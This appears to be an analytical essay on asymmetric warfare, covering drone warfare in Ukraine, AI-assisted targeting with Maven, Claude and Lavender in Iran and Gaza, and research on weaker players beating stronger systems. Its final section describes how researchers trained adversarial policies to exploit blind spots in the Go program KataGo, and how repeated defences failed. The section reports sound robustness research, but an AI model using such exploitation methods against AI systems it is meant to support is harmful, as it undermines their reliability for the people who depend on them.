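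Jamming also disrupted the JDAM, an American kit that turns an ordinary bomb into a satellite-guided one, but the manufacturer supplied a patch and Ukraine kept using it, according to Defence Blog's *US-made weapons in Ukraine struggle against Russian jamming*. Ukrainian officials complained that the process for getting such changes was too bureaucratic. Soldiers who fly FPVs can reprogram them or print new parts near the front, whereas changes to an American-made shell have to wait for the manufacturer. Excalibur therefore failed partly because its own side was slow to adapt it.

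### The Black Sea

Ukraine had almost no navy left after the first weeks of the war, yet it drove much of Russia's Black Sea Fleet out of the fleet's main base at Sevastopol, in Crimea. Ukrainian missiles sank the flagship, the cruiser *Moskva*, in April 2022. Ukraine attacked Sevastopol with remote-controlled explosive boats in October 2022, and in September 2023 it used British and French cruise missiles to damage a submarine and a landing ship in dry dock there. By that autumn, about a year after the first boat raid, Russia was moving its most valuable ships east to Novorossiysk, and merchant ships were sailing from Odesa again.

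Early in 2024, Ukrainian sea drones sank a missile corvette, a landing ship and a patrol ship within five weeks. Ukraine's armed forces claimed that February to have put about a third of Russia's Black Sea Fleet out of action. That count includes damaged ships and ships hit by missiles, so it overstates what the drones did alone. Russia responded by putting barriers across harbours, adding guns to its ships, and hunting the drones with helicopters. Ukraine then fitted some sea drones with anti-aircraft missiles and reported shooting down a helicopter in December 2024. Newer sea drones carry aerial drones to within reach of Crimea and the Russian coast, Kazocins told The Canadian Press.

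Le Gleut and colleagues present the campaign as proof that a modest naval power can contest a larger fleet's freedom of action. The campaign is the clearest case of denial in the war. Russia lost the ability to blockade Odesa or threaten a landing there, although Ukraine does not control the Black Sea and Russian ships have kept firing cruise missiles from farther away.

### Drones by the million

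In 2022 seven Ukrainian companies made about 5,000 drones a year, and by 2025 more than 500 companies made 4.5 million, according to the Australian Army Research Centre's *Drones in Modern Warfare*. Le Gleut and colleagues expect more than 10 million in 2026 and report that Ukraine uses up to 15,000 a day. These figures come largely from Ukrainian officials and sometimes conflict. La Grande Conversation's *Après l'obus, le drone* (2026) gives FPV output in 2024 as about 20,000 a month, whereas President Volodymyr Zelensky's total of over two million for that year works out at more than 160,000 a month.

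Russia's production of long-range drones has grown as fast. La Grande Conversation reports that the Russian plant at Alabuga, in Tatarstan, made about 100 Shaheds a month in 2023 and 5,000 to 6,000 a month by mid-2026. Bronk judged in 2025 that Russian forces were already using more drones overall than Ukraine's. Russia was often later to adopt an idea, but it could produce the resulting weapons in larger numbers. The Lowy Institute attributes the quick spread of Russia's countermeasures against interceptors to its larger industry.

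Both armies get nearly all their drone motors, batteries and flight controllers from China's consumer electronics industry, and the Chinese company DJI holds 70 to 90 percent of the world market for civilian drones. If China cut off only one army, that army would probably be hurt far more than it has been by any single countermeasure.

### Have drones transformed war?

One view is that the side that learns fastest wins, and that machines are speeding up the learning. In *Ukraine's Drone War*, the defence analyst Can Kasapoglu describes a "hyperwar" in which AI, sensors and software speed up the cycle of observing, deciding and acting to machine speed, and argues that Ukraine can wear Russia down with robots and data. Kazocins argues that armies that adapt quickly gain the advantage, and warns NATO against stockpiling today's best drones.

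Considerable evidence supports this reading. Drones cause about 80 percent of Russian losses, according to Le Gleut and colleagues. Anything that moves in a belt about 20 kilometres wide along the front may come under attack within a very short time. In April 2026 Zelensky announced that Ukraine had captured a position using only ground robots and drones, which he called a first in the war. A company whose interceptor flew at a NATO exercise in Latvia gets weekly battlefield reports through a partner in Kyiv that works with more than 100 Ukrainian units.

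Not every part of the Ukrainian effort moves quickly, however. Lyuba Shipovich, whose organisation helps the army with technology, told The Strategist that a mobile drone repair workshop, invented in early 2023, took nine months to certify, although her own organisation had written the criteria. The Modern War Institute at West Point finds that Ukraine produces a better drone or jammer in record time, but has no single body responsible for a whole task such as protecting the airspace over Kyiv. Ground robots are also vulnerable to flying drones, which almost always destroy them in duels, according to Thierry Berthier, a specialist whom the French senators consulted.

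Bronk instead attributes the role of cheap drones in the war to air power being "mutually denied", as he put it in Defense News' *Britain's Royal Air Force chief says drone swarms ready*. Russia lost nearly a dozen modern fighters and bombers in the first two weeks, Meduza reports, and its aircraft soon stopped flying beyond the front line. Ukrainian aircraft could not operate freely over Russian positions either. An air force that controls the sky can drop guided bombs costing $20,000 to $30,000 each, several from one jet, on tanks, depots and command posts. Neither side could do that deep in the other's territory, so both used cheap drones instead.

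In the RUSI article, Bronk adds that Ukraine turned to drones partly because it was short of soldiers, shells and other equipment. Commanders still value anti-tank missiles and artillery for stopping an assault, because these react faster and destroy vehicles more reliably. Drones kill as many Russians as they do because minefields, artillery and missiles have already slowed and scattered the attackers. Most drones never reach a target, and not every hit does decisive damage. Russia has also had time to specialise. It set up a drone centre called Rubicon in summer 2024, and Ukrainian drone pilots died in growing numbers through the spring and summer of 2025 as Russian forces learned to locate and attack them.

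Bronk better explains why drones matter so much in this war. Ukraine stopped the first Russian offensives mainly with artillery, anti-tank missiles and infantry, before FPVs were common, which fits Bronk's account of FPVs as a substitute for aircraft and shells. That account also implies that cheap drones would be less effective against an opponent able to win control of the air, and Bronk cites Israel's air campaign against Iran as an example.

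The claim that the drones' edge fades has held up less well. Bronk argued in 2025 that Ukraine was still slowly losing ground despite its skill with drones, but by autumn 2026 Russia was losing slightly more ground than it took. The edge of each type of drone did fade, but Ukraine found new ways to use drones in combination. In May 2026 Bronk observed in The Independent's *How Ukraine's new drone tactics are causing chaos for the Russian army* (2026) that long-range strikes had forced Russia to spread its air defences away from the front, which opened the way for mid-range attacks. Cheap drones were doing part of the work that Bronk had assigned to aircraft.

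### Mutual denial

Quick adaptation helped Ukraine survive, but it has not consistently favoured the weaker side. Defense.info judged in mid-2025 that Russia stayed one cycle behind Ukrainian innovations, yet Russia was first to use fibre-optic drones and responded quickly to interceptors. Each side learns about the other's inventions within weeks from captured drones and published videos. Both also use similar AI for guidance and identifying targets, and neither is more than months ahead. The war therefore provides much evidence about adaptation between near equals, but little about adaptation against an opponent decades ahead.

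In the air war, the two sides' efforts offset each other. Theatrum Belli's *Drones, l'angle mort de la survivabilité* cites a RUSI estimate that only 10 percent of Ukrainian attack drones reach their targets in Russia. In March 2026, Russia claimed to have intercepted 7,347 Ukrainian drones and Ukraine claimed to have intercepted 5,935 Russian ones. Outsiders cannot check either figure. But a low success rate can be enough when the weapon is cheap. At the rate RUSI estimates, and if interception accounted for every failure, the Russian claim would mean about 800 drones got through that month.

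*Map shows how Ukraine war shifted* (Cole, 2026) finds that the front changed little between May and November. A Ukrainian operation that began in late May kept Russia from encircling the fortified cities of the Donetsk region, and in September and October Russia lost more ground than it gained. *The Ground War Slowed. It Did Not Turn* (Jomini of the West, 2026) reports that the last week of November was Russia's sixth in a row with a net loss of ground. According to the newsletter, Russia's autumn offensive in the Donbas, the eastern region that Moscow wants in full, has very likely run out of strength. However, it also reports that Ukraine took no ground that week, that Russia advanced north of Kharkiv, and that the freezing ground was beginning to favour vehicles.

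Both sides continued long-range attacks. Ukrainian drones hit oil installations more than 1,100 kilometres inside Russia, and President Vladimir Putin acknowledged the rising economic cost. Russia launched 917 attack drones that week, its fewest in 14 weeks, but more of them had jet engines and a larger share got through.

As of 5 December 2026 the war had not ended. Russian and Ukrainian negotiators met in Abu Dhabi on 10 and 11 November, for the first time since February, and agreed on a large prisoner exchange. They made no visible progress on Russia's demand that Ukraine give up the parts of the Donbas it still holds. Zelensky is ready to freeze the fighting along the present front, and warns that Russia would lose a million troops seizing the further 6,000 square kilometres it wants (Zoria, 2026, *Ukraine's president is ready to freeze the war where it stands*). In early December European,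 Ukrainian and American officials met to agree on a common position for the next talks with Russia (Fenbert, 2026, *Officials from Europe, Ukraine, US meet to align positions*).

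## AI-assisted targeting in Iran and Gaza

Russia and Ukraine are too close in technology for their war to show what happens when one side is far ahead. The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026 is the closest test so far. American planners had a commercial language model in their targeting software, while Iran had no comparable AI. American and Israeli aircraft also dominated the sky. The test is imperfect because the United States would have had overwhelming air power even without AI, and nobody can say exactly how much AI added to the damage.

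### What Maven does

The American software was the Maven Smart System, made by the data company Palantir. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 because drones were recording far more video than analysts could watch. By the account in CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, a strike goes through roughly these steps:

1. Maven gathers data from satellites, drones, radar, intercepted signals and documents on one map. Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, used 179 sources in 2024 and has added many since.
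2. Computer-vision models search the images for objects such as vehicles and draw a yellow box around each possible target.
3. An analyst checks the label.
4. An algorithm ranks the aircraft and other weapons that could hit the target by time to strike, distance and fuel.
5. An officer picks one and orders the strike from the same screen.
6. Drones or satellites film the result, and analysts use the footage to assess the damage.

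Before Project Maven, staff moved this information by hand among eight or nine separate systems. Drew Cukor, the project's founding director, recalled that analysts had spent 97 percent of their time collecting data and 3 percent analysing it.

The language model was Claude, made by Anthropic. Palantir announced in November 2024 that it would bring Claude to classified networks. An officer can question it in ordinary English, and it can look for patterns over time in thousands of detections. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, adds that commanders can ask the combined system for lists of targets such as radar stations or missile batteries, ranked by importance, and get new lists within minutes of a strike.

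Accounts differ on how much the language model contributed. Feldstein's *The Unintended Consequences of Iran's Asymmetric Strategy and America's AI War* (2026) credits the combined system with producing coordinates, recommending weapons and drafting legal justifications. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) describes Claude as an add-on, because the parts of Maven that combine data and assess damage are older than any language model. It says Claude does not recommend targets itself and mainly helps people use the components that do. Defense One's account of the division of labour is more convincing, since Maven was already much faster than older methods in exercises held before Claude was added.

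Maven shortens the time between stages of the military's usual targeting procedure but has not replaced it. Intelligence staff still build a database of possible targets and a list of places not to strike, a specialist matches targets to munitions, a lawyer advises the commander, and planners turn the database into orders for aircrews. Pentagon policy requires a person to select every target.

During a 2026 dispute with the Pentagon, Anthropic refused to drop contract terms that restricted the use of Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, according to CSIS. The Pentagon labelled the company a supply chain risk, and President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude within six months. Press reports nevertheless describe the military using Claude in the Iran war.

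### Thirteen thousand targets

In exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 soldiers using Maven matched the performance of the targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which had more than 2,000 staff. In Iran, American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, which CSIS calls a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven. The opening strikes killed the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Klare reports a White House count of more than 13,000 targets hit by the time a ceasefire began on 8 April, including over 2,000 for command and control and 1,500 for air defence.

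AI also helped protect aircrews. According to The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* (2026), the head of Air Force Special Operations Command credited it with cutting the time to get a threat warning into a cockpit from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds.

Finding targets soon stopped being the main limit on the campaign. Feldstein quotes a book on Project Maven that puts its capacity with language models at 5,000 targets a day. But 13,000 targets in 38 days is about 340 a day, and *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling* (Arquilla, 2026) gives an average of around 500 a day for the opening weeks. Aircraft, munitions and the number of targets worth hitting probably limited the pace. By July the head of Central Command, Admiral Brad Cooper, was reporting that the target list "had been mostly exhausted", according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed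 by AI* (O'Connor, 2026).

The speed left little time to check targets. On the first day, an American cruise missile hit an elementary school in the southern city of Minab. Livingstone (2026), in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push*, reports at least 168 deaths, more than 100 of them children under 12. The building had stood inside a Revolutionary Guards compound until a wall separated the two sometime between 2013 and 2016. The Defense Intelligence Agency apparently missed the change, and Central Command did not catch the mistake.

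Whether AI had any part in this is unclear, and officials told The New York Times that human error was the likelier cause. Arquilla blames the Air Force's pursuit of speed. At 500 targets a day, each target gets less than three minutes, and nobody compared the old record with recent satellite images. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told Newsweek that AI that merely copies existing military tasks will make the same errors faster, and that armies learn from those errors only if somebody checks the results.

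### Iran's response

Iran had prepared for such a war for four decades. After the 1979 revolution it could no longer get parts for its American aircraft and tanks, and Iraq invaded the next year. Feldstein writes that Iran then began building its own drones and missiles, and presented its first drone in 1985. By 2026, analysts estimated that it had 2,500 to 4,000 ballistic missiles and thousands of drones, perhaps as many as 80,000. Iran did most of its adapting in peacetime, as did the Yugoslav battery commander who shot down a stealth aircraft in 1999.

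In the first week, Iran launched over 2,000 drones and 500 ballistic missiles. Sources agree that it had launched about 4,400 drones by the April ceasefire, but they disagree on the number of missiles. Feldstein counts more than 1,300, while Scharre, in *Losing the War of the Future* (Foreign Affairs, 2026), counts more than 2,200. The counts may differ because, for example, one includes only ballistic missiles and the other includes all missiles.

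By late March, Central Command reported that Iranian launches had dropped by more than 90 percent. *Iranian strikes target the infrastructure behind US airpower* (Scanlon, 2026) describes the remaining attacks as more selective. Iran could not shoot down many aircraft, so it attacked the equipment on the ground that they depend on, which cannot evade attack. On 13 March it damaged five refuelling tankers at an air base in Saudi Arabia, and on 27 March it hit an E-3, a flying radar and command post that Feldstein values at $540 million. It also destroyed a $300 million radar in Jordan that guided THAAD, an American system for intercepting ballistic missiles.

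An analysis by The Washington Post, reprinted by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), found at least 228 damaged or destroyed structures and pieces of equipment at American bases, far more than the US government had acknowledged. The analysis used images from Iranian state media, which had an interest in showing heavy damage. Ynet's *Satellite images reveal heavy damage to US bases across Mideast* reports that the Post verified 109 of the images, partly by comparing them with pictures from a European Union satellite system. Feldstein thinks Russia probably helped Iran aim, which would mean that Iran, like North Vietnam, had support from a more advanced country.

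These attacks killed seven American service members and did not stop the bombing. Iran did more damage to the economies of the Gulf. It hit over 80 energy facilities, severely damaging a third of them, and cut Qatar's liquefied natural gas shipments by 17 percent. It then closed the Strait of Hormuz, the narrow outlet of the Persian Gulf, with mines, drones, small boats and anti-ship missiles. Semafor's *Iran reportedly maintains access to missile sites along Hormuz* put the lost oil supply at over a billion barrels by May.

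Iran also recovered much of what the bombing had disabled. American intelligence assessments from early May, described in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. intelligence shows Iran retains substantial missile capabilities* (2026), found that Iran could again use 30 of its 33 missile sites along the strait and had regained access to about 90 percent of its underground missile facilities. This suggests that many strikes blocked entrances without destroying the facilities behind them. If so, Iran countered those strikes by digging out the entrances.

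The same assessments put Iran's remaining missiles at roughly 70 percent of its pre-war stockpile, according to Al Arabiya's *US intelligence says Iran retains major missile capabilities* (2026). That is hard to reconcile with the other estimates. If Iran had started with 4,000 missiles, the highest estimate, and fired only 1,300, the lowest, it would have had 67.5 percent left even if the bombing had destroyed none. Either Iran had more missiles than analysts thought, or it built new ones during the war, or one of the counts is wrong.

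### What Iran lost

Iran suffered far greater losses in the war than its enemies did. Feldstein reports that the strikes killed most of Iran's senior leaders, severely degraded its navy and caused $270 billion in economic damage, equal to 57 percent of its annual output. At least 1,700 people died. The New York Times verified damage to 22 schools and 17 health facilities, while the Iranian Red Crescent counted 763 schools and 316 health facilities.

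Iran also suffered real military losses. Admiral Cooper argued that the campaign had met its objectives in under 40 days by reducing Iran's ability to threaten the region. The director of the Defense Intelligence Agency, quoted by Fox News, told Congress that Iran's forces were significantly degraded but kept thousands of missiles and attack drones. Iran never came close to defeating the United States outright, but it did deny the United States some of its aims. The Iranian government survived under Khamenei's son, and Boot notes in *The Iran War's Hard Lessons* that the campaign did not secure Iran's stockpile of nearly 1,000 pounds of enriched uranium.

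### The price of an interception

The war's best-known numbers are the prices of Iranian weapons and of the interceptors used to stop them. Boot puts the most common version of Iran's Shahed attack drone at about $35,000. Feldstein puts an Iranian ballistic missile at $1 million to $2 million, an American Patriot interceptor at $3.7 million and a THAAD interceptor at $12.7 million. Defenders normally fire two interceptors at each incoming weapon in case one misses. The last column shows the resulting cost-exchange ratio.

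| Attacking weapon | Defence | Attacker spends | Defender spends | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shahed drone | Two Patriots | $35,000 | $7.4 million | 211 |
| Shahed drone | One Patriot | $35,000 | $3.7 million | 106 |
| Ballistic missile | Two THAADs | $1–2 million | $25.4 million | 13–25 |
| Ballistic missile | Two Patriots | $1–2 million | $7.4 million | 4–7 |
| Shahed drone | Two $1,000 interceptor drones | $35,000 | $2,000 | 0.06 |

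Other published prices change the first figure considerably. Feldstein prices a Shahed at $20,000 to $50,000, while Boot prices a Patriot at $3.4 million and Small Wars Journal prices its newest version at $3.9 million. At these prices, two Patriots could cost 136 to 390 times as much as the drone.

The cost imbalance was much smaller over the whole campaign. *Scaling Patriot Production* (Foreign Policy Research Institute, 2026) reports that coalition forces fired at least 1,700 Patriots in five weeks (Boot gives a similar number in only 16 days), which would cost about $6.3 billion. Iran's 4,400 drones would have cost about $154 million, and its missiles between $1.3 billion (1,300 at $1 million each) and $4.4 billion (2,200 at $2 million each). By these figures, the coalition spent between 1.4 and 4.3 times as much on Patriots as Iran spent on everything it launched. Counting other interceptors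 would raise the ratio, but it would stay far below 211 because most of Iran's spending was on ballistic missiles.

### Why the ratio does not decide the outcome

The ratio leaves out the value of what the defender protects. Two Patriots cost $7.4 million. Firing them to save an empty warehouse makes no financial sense, but firing them to save a $540 million E-3 does if the incoming weapon has more than about a 1.4 percent chance of destroying the aircraft.

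It also leaves out what each side can afford. Feldstein puts the total American cost at more than $25 billion, less than a tenth of one percent of the country's annual output. Iran lost more than half of its annual output. If the war had been decided by whose money ran out first, the exchange of drones for Patriots would barely have affected the result.

Iran can do more harm by depleting stocks that money cannot quickly replace. Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Over 5000 Munitions Shot in the First 96 Hours* (2026) describes an Iranian plan to trade cheap weapons for scarce interceptors, and notes that two weeks into the war the Pentagon was already moving air defences from the Indo-Pacific to the Middle East. By late July the United States had 759 to 827 Patriots left, about a third of its pre-war stock, and 234 to 278 of its 452 THAAD interceptors, according to CSIS estimates reported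 by Stars and Stripes (2026). Although the Pentagon signed a $4.76 billion contract in April to speed up Patriot production, CSIS's *Rebuilding U.S. Missile Inventory* projects that both stocks will need three years or more to recover. CBS News' *Ousted general warned of years-long missile defense shortage before Iran war* (2026) reports that General Randy George, whom the defence secretary has since removed as Army chief of staff, warned before the war of a shortage lasting into 2030.

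The United States can still fight despite the shortage. Analysts in ABC News' *Crucial US missile stockpiles 'extremely low', official says* (2026) thought the country could still escalate to full-scale war with Iran. In November, Park (2026) judged in *Munition Inventories* that some stocks were in good shape and a few were critically short. The shortage may do more harm in a war with China, where the same interceptors would have to protect American bases.

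A defender can also change the cost ratio. Ukraine's interceptor drones cost as little as $1,000, far less than the Shaheds they stop. The United States had watched Russia fire Shaheds at Ukraine for more than three years but, as Boot notes, had fielded no low-cost defence against drones when the Iran war began. Gulf states signed agreements for Ukrainian help only after the attacks had started. Adopting interceptor drones earlier would have solved only part of the problem, because they cannot stop ballistic missiles, and the CSIS analysts see no good alternative to Patriot and THAAD for that.

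### From ceasefire to blockade

The ceasefire of 8 April did not end the war. The United States and Iran signed a memorandum in June, but fighting broke out again within weeks, and Trump declared the ceasefire over on 11 July (Holland and Alashray, 2026, *Trump says US, Iran agree to continue talks but ceasefire over*). A few days later the United States began a naval blockade of Iranian ports. In August it threatened to continue the blockade indefinitely, while Iran kept attacking ships that crossed the Strait of Hormuz without its permission (Saul, Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Hormuz traffic slows further after US threatens more economic pressure on Iran*).

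Talks through Qatari mediators ended without a breakthrough at the start of November (Reuters, *Iran says contacts over ending war continue after talks finish*, 2026). O'Connor reported on 26 November that Iran was still striking American forces in the region and the few tankers that risked entering the strait, and that Trump and Vice President Vance had acknowledged the war probably contributed to their party's losses in the midterm elections. In early December, ABC News' *Iran live updates* (2026) described stalled talks and continuing strikes by both sides, though at much lower intensity than in March.

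Estimates of how far Iran has closed the Strait of Hormuz depend on what is counted. EconoTimes' *Hormuz Transponder-Visible Crossings Fall to 6% of Prewar Baseline* (2026) puts visible traffic at about eight ships a day, compared with a pre-war average of about 138. But many tankers now sail with their transponders switched off or under naval escort. Strategic Energy Map's *Strait of Hormuz* (2026) cites ship-tracking data that put crude exports through the strait in early October only about 40 percent below the pre-war level. The closure is therefore far from total, though still very costly.

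The blockade hurts Iran as well. United Against Nuclear Iran's *Iran Shipping Update* (2026) reports that the blockade has significantly constrained Iran's oil exports, though the group campaigns against the Iranian government. Each side is keeping the other from using the same waters, and each appears to expect the other to give in first.

### Gaza

Israel had a large technological advantage over Hamas, the Islamist movement that ruled the Gaza Strip, but did not anticipate the attack of 7 October 2023. Less than two years earlier, it had finished a new border barrier with cameras, radar and underground sensors. Hamas used small drones to drop explosives on the cameras and remote-controlled guns, then broke through the fence with explosives and bulldozers. The attackers killed about 1,200 people and took some 250 hostages. Israeli intelligence had obtained a detailed plan for such an attack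 more than a year before, but officers judged it beyond Hamas's abilities, an error that better sensors would not have corrected.

In the war that followed, Israel used several AI systems to choose targets. One of them, Lavender, scored Gaza's residents on how closely their data resembled that of known militants. Feldstein reports that it marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as possible targets in the first weeks, that officers sometimes had only 20 seconds to approve a name, and that the system was wrong in about 10 percent of cases. These figures come from Israeli intelligence officers who spoke to journalists anonymously. The army denies using AI to identify militants and describes the system as a database for cross-checking intelligence.

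If the reported rate is right, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people had weak links to armed groups or none. Feldstein infers that thousands of civilians were wounded or killed by mistake, though this depends on how many of the marked people Israel attacked. The rate does not measure how many militants Lavender missed, and it does not count the relatives and neighbours who died in strikes on people the system had identified correctly.

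Hamas lost much more than Iran did. By the ceasefire of October 2025, Israel had killed Yahya Sinwar, who planned the October 2023 attack, and nearly all of his senior commanders. It had also destroyed most of the group's rockets and taken control of more than half of Gaza. Gaza's health ministry had counted more than 67,000 dead, without separating fighters from civilians. Yet Hamas kept many of its tunnels, and within days its armed men were back on the streets in areas that Israeli troops had left. In January 2025 the US secretary of state, Antony Blinken, said that Hamas had recruited almost as many fighters as it had lost. A system that identifies fighters from past data will always lag behind an organisation that replaces them at that rate.

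### Why the bombing did not settle the war

Most commentators on the Iran war conclude that the AI worked but the strategy failed. Feldstein told Newsweek that leaders had confused the speed and scale of strikes with victory. Boot quotes the former defence secretary James Mattis: "Targetry never makes up for a lack of strategy." Their argument is persuasive for the largest American aims, because no target list, however quickly Maven produced it, included a target whose destruction would make Iran's government fall or hand over its uranium.

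But this explanation gives the targeting too much credit. If only the strategy had failed, Iran's missile force should have stayed broken, but Iran regained most of its sites within about a month of the ceasefire. A count of targets struck does not distinguish a destroyed missile from one behind a blocked tunnel. The Americans made a similar error in Laos, where they overestimated their success because they could not inspect the wreckage. Maven processed the available information much faster, but its sensors could not detect what was under a mountain.

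Others credit Iran's cheap weapons. Feldstein, who accepts much of this view, writes that Iran "played a weak hand as capably as circumstances permitted". The drones clearly forced the coalition to use up interceptors and damaged expensive equipment. But the CSIS analysts judge the air defence campaign largely successful, and Iran's launches had fallen steeply before the ceasefire. Some of the most damaging weapons were also ballistic missiles, which took a national industry decades to develop, so Iran is low-tech only in comparison with the United States.

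Geography partly explains why a few weapons had such a large effect. About a fifth of the world's traded oil used to pass along Iran's coast through the Strait of Hormuz. Iran can stop that trade by frightening shipowners and their crews, without sinking the American navy. EconoTimes cites a count of 33 strikes on commercial ships in November, about one a day. The same arsenal in a landlocked country would have threatened its neighbours but not the fuel prices that matter in American elections. Iran and Iraq attacked hundreds of merchant ships in the Gulf during the 1980s, yet most traffic kept moving. Cheap, accurate drones and missiles seem to have made the same coastline much more dangerous.

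Mack attributed colonial defeats to unequal stakes, and that explanation also fits the Iran war. Iran's rulers were fighting for survival, whereas Trump promised in October not to attack before the November elections and had not sent an army to occupy the country. The explanation fits Gaza much less well. Israel regarded that war as vital, kept troops there for two years and accepted enormous destruction, yet Hamas survived as an organisation, though with a fraction of its former power. The tunnels, the hostages and the supply of new recruits mattered more than Israel's willingness to continue.

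The strait and the weapons that threatened it best explain Iran's ability to hold out, and the unequal stakes best explain Washington's reluctance to go further. The American lead in AI made choosing targets much faster, but it did not produce more interceptors or reveal what lay underground. A lead that also did those things would be a different kind of advantage from the one Iran faced.

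## Tests and war games in which weaker players beat stronger systems

Researchers can repeat a game thousands of times and change one thing at a time, but they can't rerun the Iran war without Maven to see how much difference the software made. The weaker player has won some of these games, and the best documented example is a board game.

### A poor player that beat KataGo

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid, trying to enclose territory. A player who surrounds a group of enemy stones removes it from the board. KataGo, a free program, plays Go far better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a second program, the adversary, solely to beat KataGo.

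Go programs usually improve by playing against themselves, but the adversary played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. When it looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The adversary started with random moves against early, weak versions of KataGo. When it won often enough, the researchers moved it on to stronger versions, and then to versions that searched more deeply before each move. The researchers could run KataGo on any position, but they gave the adversary no access to the network's internal values.

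The first adversary the researchers trained won by leading KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game under the scoring rules for computer Go while KataGo was behind on points. It beat KataGo without search in 99.9 percent of games, after training with 0.13 percent of the computing power used to train KataGo. When the researchers barred KataGo from passing early, the adversary lost all 1,000 games.

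They repeated the training against this repaired version. The new adversary got KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then surrounded the ring and captured it. KataGo usually estimated its chance of winning at above 99 percent until just before the capture, often until one move before. With KataGo searching deeply enough to be much stronger than the best human players, the adversary won 97.3 percent of 1,000 games. It still won 72 percent of 50 games when KataGo examined ten million positions a move, which takes over an hour on a good home computer. Training the adversary took 14 percent as much computing as training KataGo.

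The adversary is nevertheless a bad Go player. Tony Wang, one of the researchers and a novice at the game, beat it convincingly. According to *Human games*, a page on the project's website, the adversary was poorly prepared for Wang because it predicted his moves as if he were KataGo. But novices also beat it on a public Go server.

In game theory, a player's exploitability is how much the best possible opponent would gain against it, compared with the result of perfect play by both sides. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, and the players take each colour equally often, perfect play averages 0. An adversary that won 97 percent of its games against KataGo averaged 0.97 − 0.03 = 0.94, so KataGo's exploitability was at least 0.94 out of a possible 1. Its results against ordinary opponents gave no sign of this weakness. In theory, an idealised form of self-play leads to a strategy that nobody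 can exploit, but KataGo's training had stopped well short of such a strategy.

People could copy the ring attack. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur player on the research team, studied the adversary's games and then, without help from a computer, won more than 90 percent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He also won after giving the bot nine free stones at the start, enough for a human professional to beat almost anyone. Choi's *Human Go Player Defeated Completely by AI* cites a Financial Times report that Pelrine won 14 of 15 games in February 2023. Other players used the method against several other top programs.

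Enthusiasts and professionals had been playing KataGo for three years, since 2019, but Wang and colleagues know of nobody who had used these flaws before. An AI system with about a seventh of KataGo's training budget found the ring attack, which a person could then use without any equipment. This makes the experiment weaker evidence for the low-tech opponent. Unlike soldiers, the adversary could also lose huge numbers of games while learning, with electricity as the only expense.

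### Three attempts at a repair

KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08 percent of its training games from positions where the ring attack was under way. By May 2023 the original adversary won none of 50 games against the new network, even when KataGo searched very little. After Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further against that network, the adversary won 47 percent of games with a variant of the same attack.

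Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence again with later networks, along with two others. The first was an arms race, in which they trained KataGo against the latest adversary, then a new adversary against the improved KataGo, for nine rounds. The second replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up its reading of the board from small neighbouring areas. Some people suspected that this was why KataGo misjudged large rings, so the researchers trained a program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. This program reached roughly the level of top human players.

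None of the three withstood a newly trained adversary. The amount of search in the table is roughly the number of positions the defending program examined before each move.

| Defence | Attack | Search per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (2022 network) | Original ring attack | 4,096 | 97% |
| Ring positions in training (December 2023 network) | Retrained ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
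| Ring positions in training (December 2023 network) | "Gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
| Ring positions in training (May 2024 network) | Attack with a larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine-round arms race | Adversary from the ninth round | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine-round arms race | Adversary trained from an early version | 512 | 81% |
| Nine-round arms race | The same adversary | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Retrained ring attack | 65,536 | 78% |

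In the gift attack, which was a new idea, KataGo gave away two stones for no reason, and the rule against repeating a position then barred it from recapturing. Nearly all the other attacks were variations on the ring. Humans find these variations about equally easy to defend against, but what KataGo learned about one did not carry over to the next. Tseng and colleagues suggest that self-play may be responsible, because a program that trains only against its own style has little incentive to explore odd positions.

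The defences did make attacks less reliable and increase the computing power they required. The ninth-round adversary used 26 percent as much computing power as the program it attacked, and the 4 percent in the table is for an adversary that stopped improving against deep search. In the arms race, finding new attacks also took 18 times as much computing power as learning to stop those particular attacks.

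### Games and images in 2025 and 2026

The best Go programs probably still have blind spots, but the evidence is getting old. The newest network that Tseng and colleagues attacked dates from May 2024, and KataGo's training has continued since.

Shin Jin-seo of South Korea, the world's top-ranked Go player, beat KataGo by quite different means in July 2026, winning a formal three-game match 2–1. He began each game with two extra stones, though PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* presents his win as a first. According to Guancha's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026), the stones put him 18.5 points ahead at the start of the last game, with an estimated 99 percent chance of winning. KataGo also had only 20 seconds a move, while Shin had five hours a game.

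The result is meaningful despite the handicap, because the stronger side usually wins anyway. The game designer Frank Lantz reports in *Go Lives* that FineArt, another leading program, wins about 90 percent of casual games in which it gives professionals two stones. People in the Go world had thought one win would be a success for Shin.

Shin lost the first game badly and changed his plan. In the second, according to Yangcheng Evening News' *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), he chose a long, well-studied opening sequence that settled much of the board early and left KataGo less room to catch up. In the third, he avoided fights and held on to his territory until he could attack safely. He defended his lead by making the game smaller and simpler, which did not require a flaw in the program. A weaker army can do something similar, but only if it holds good ground from the start.

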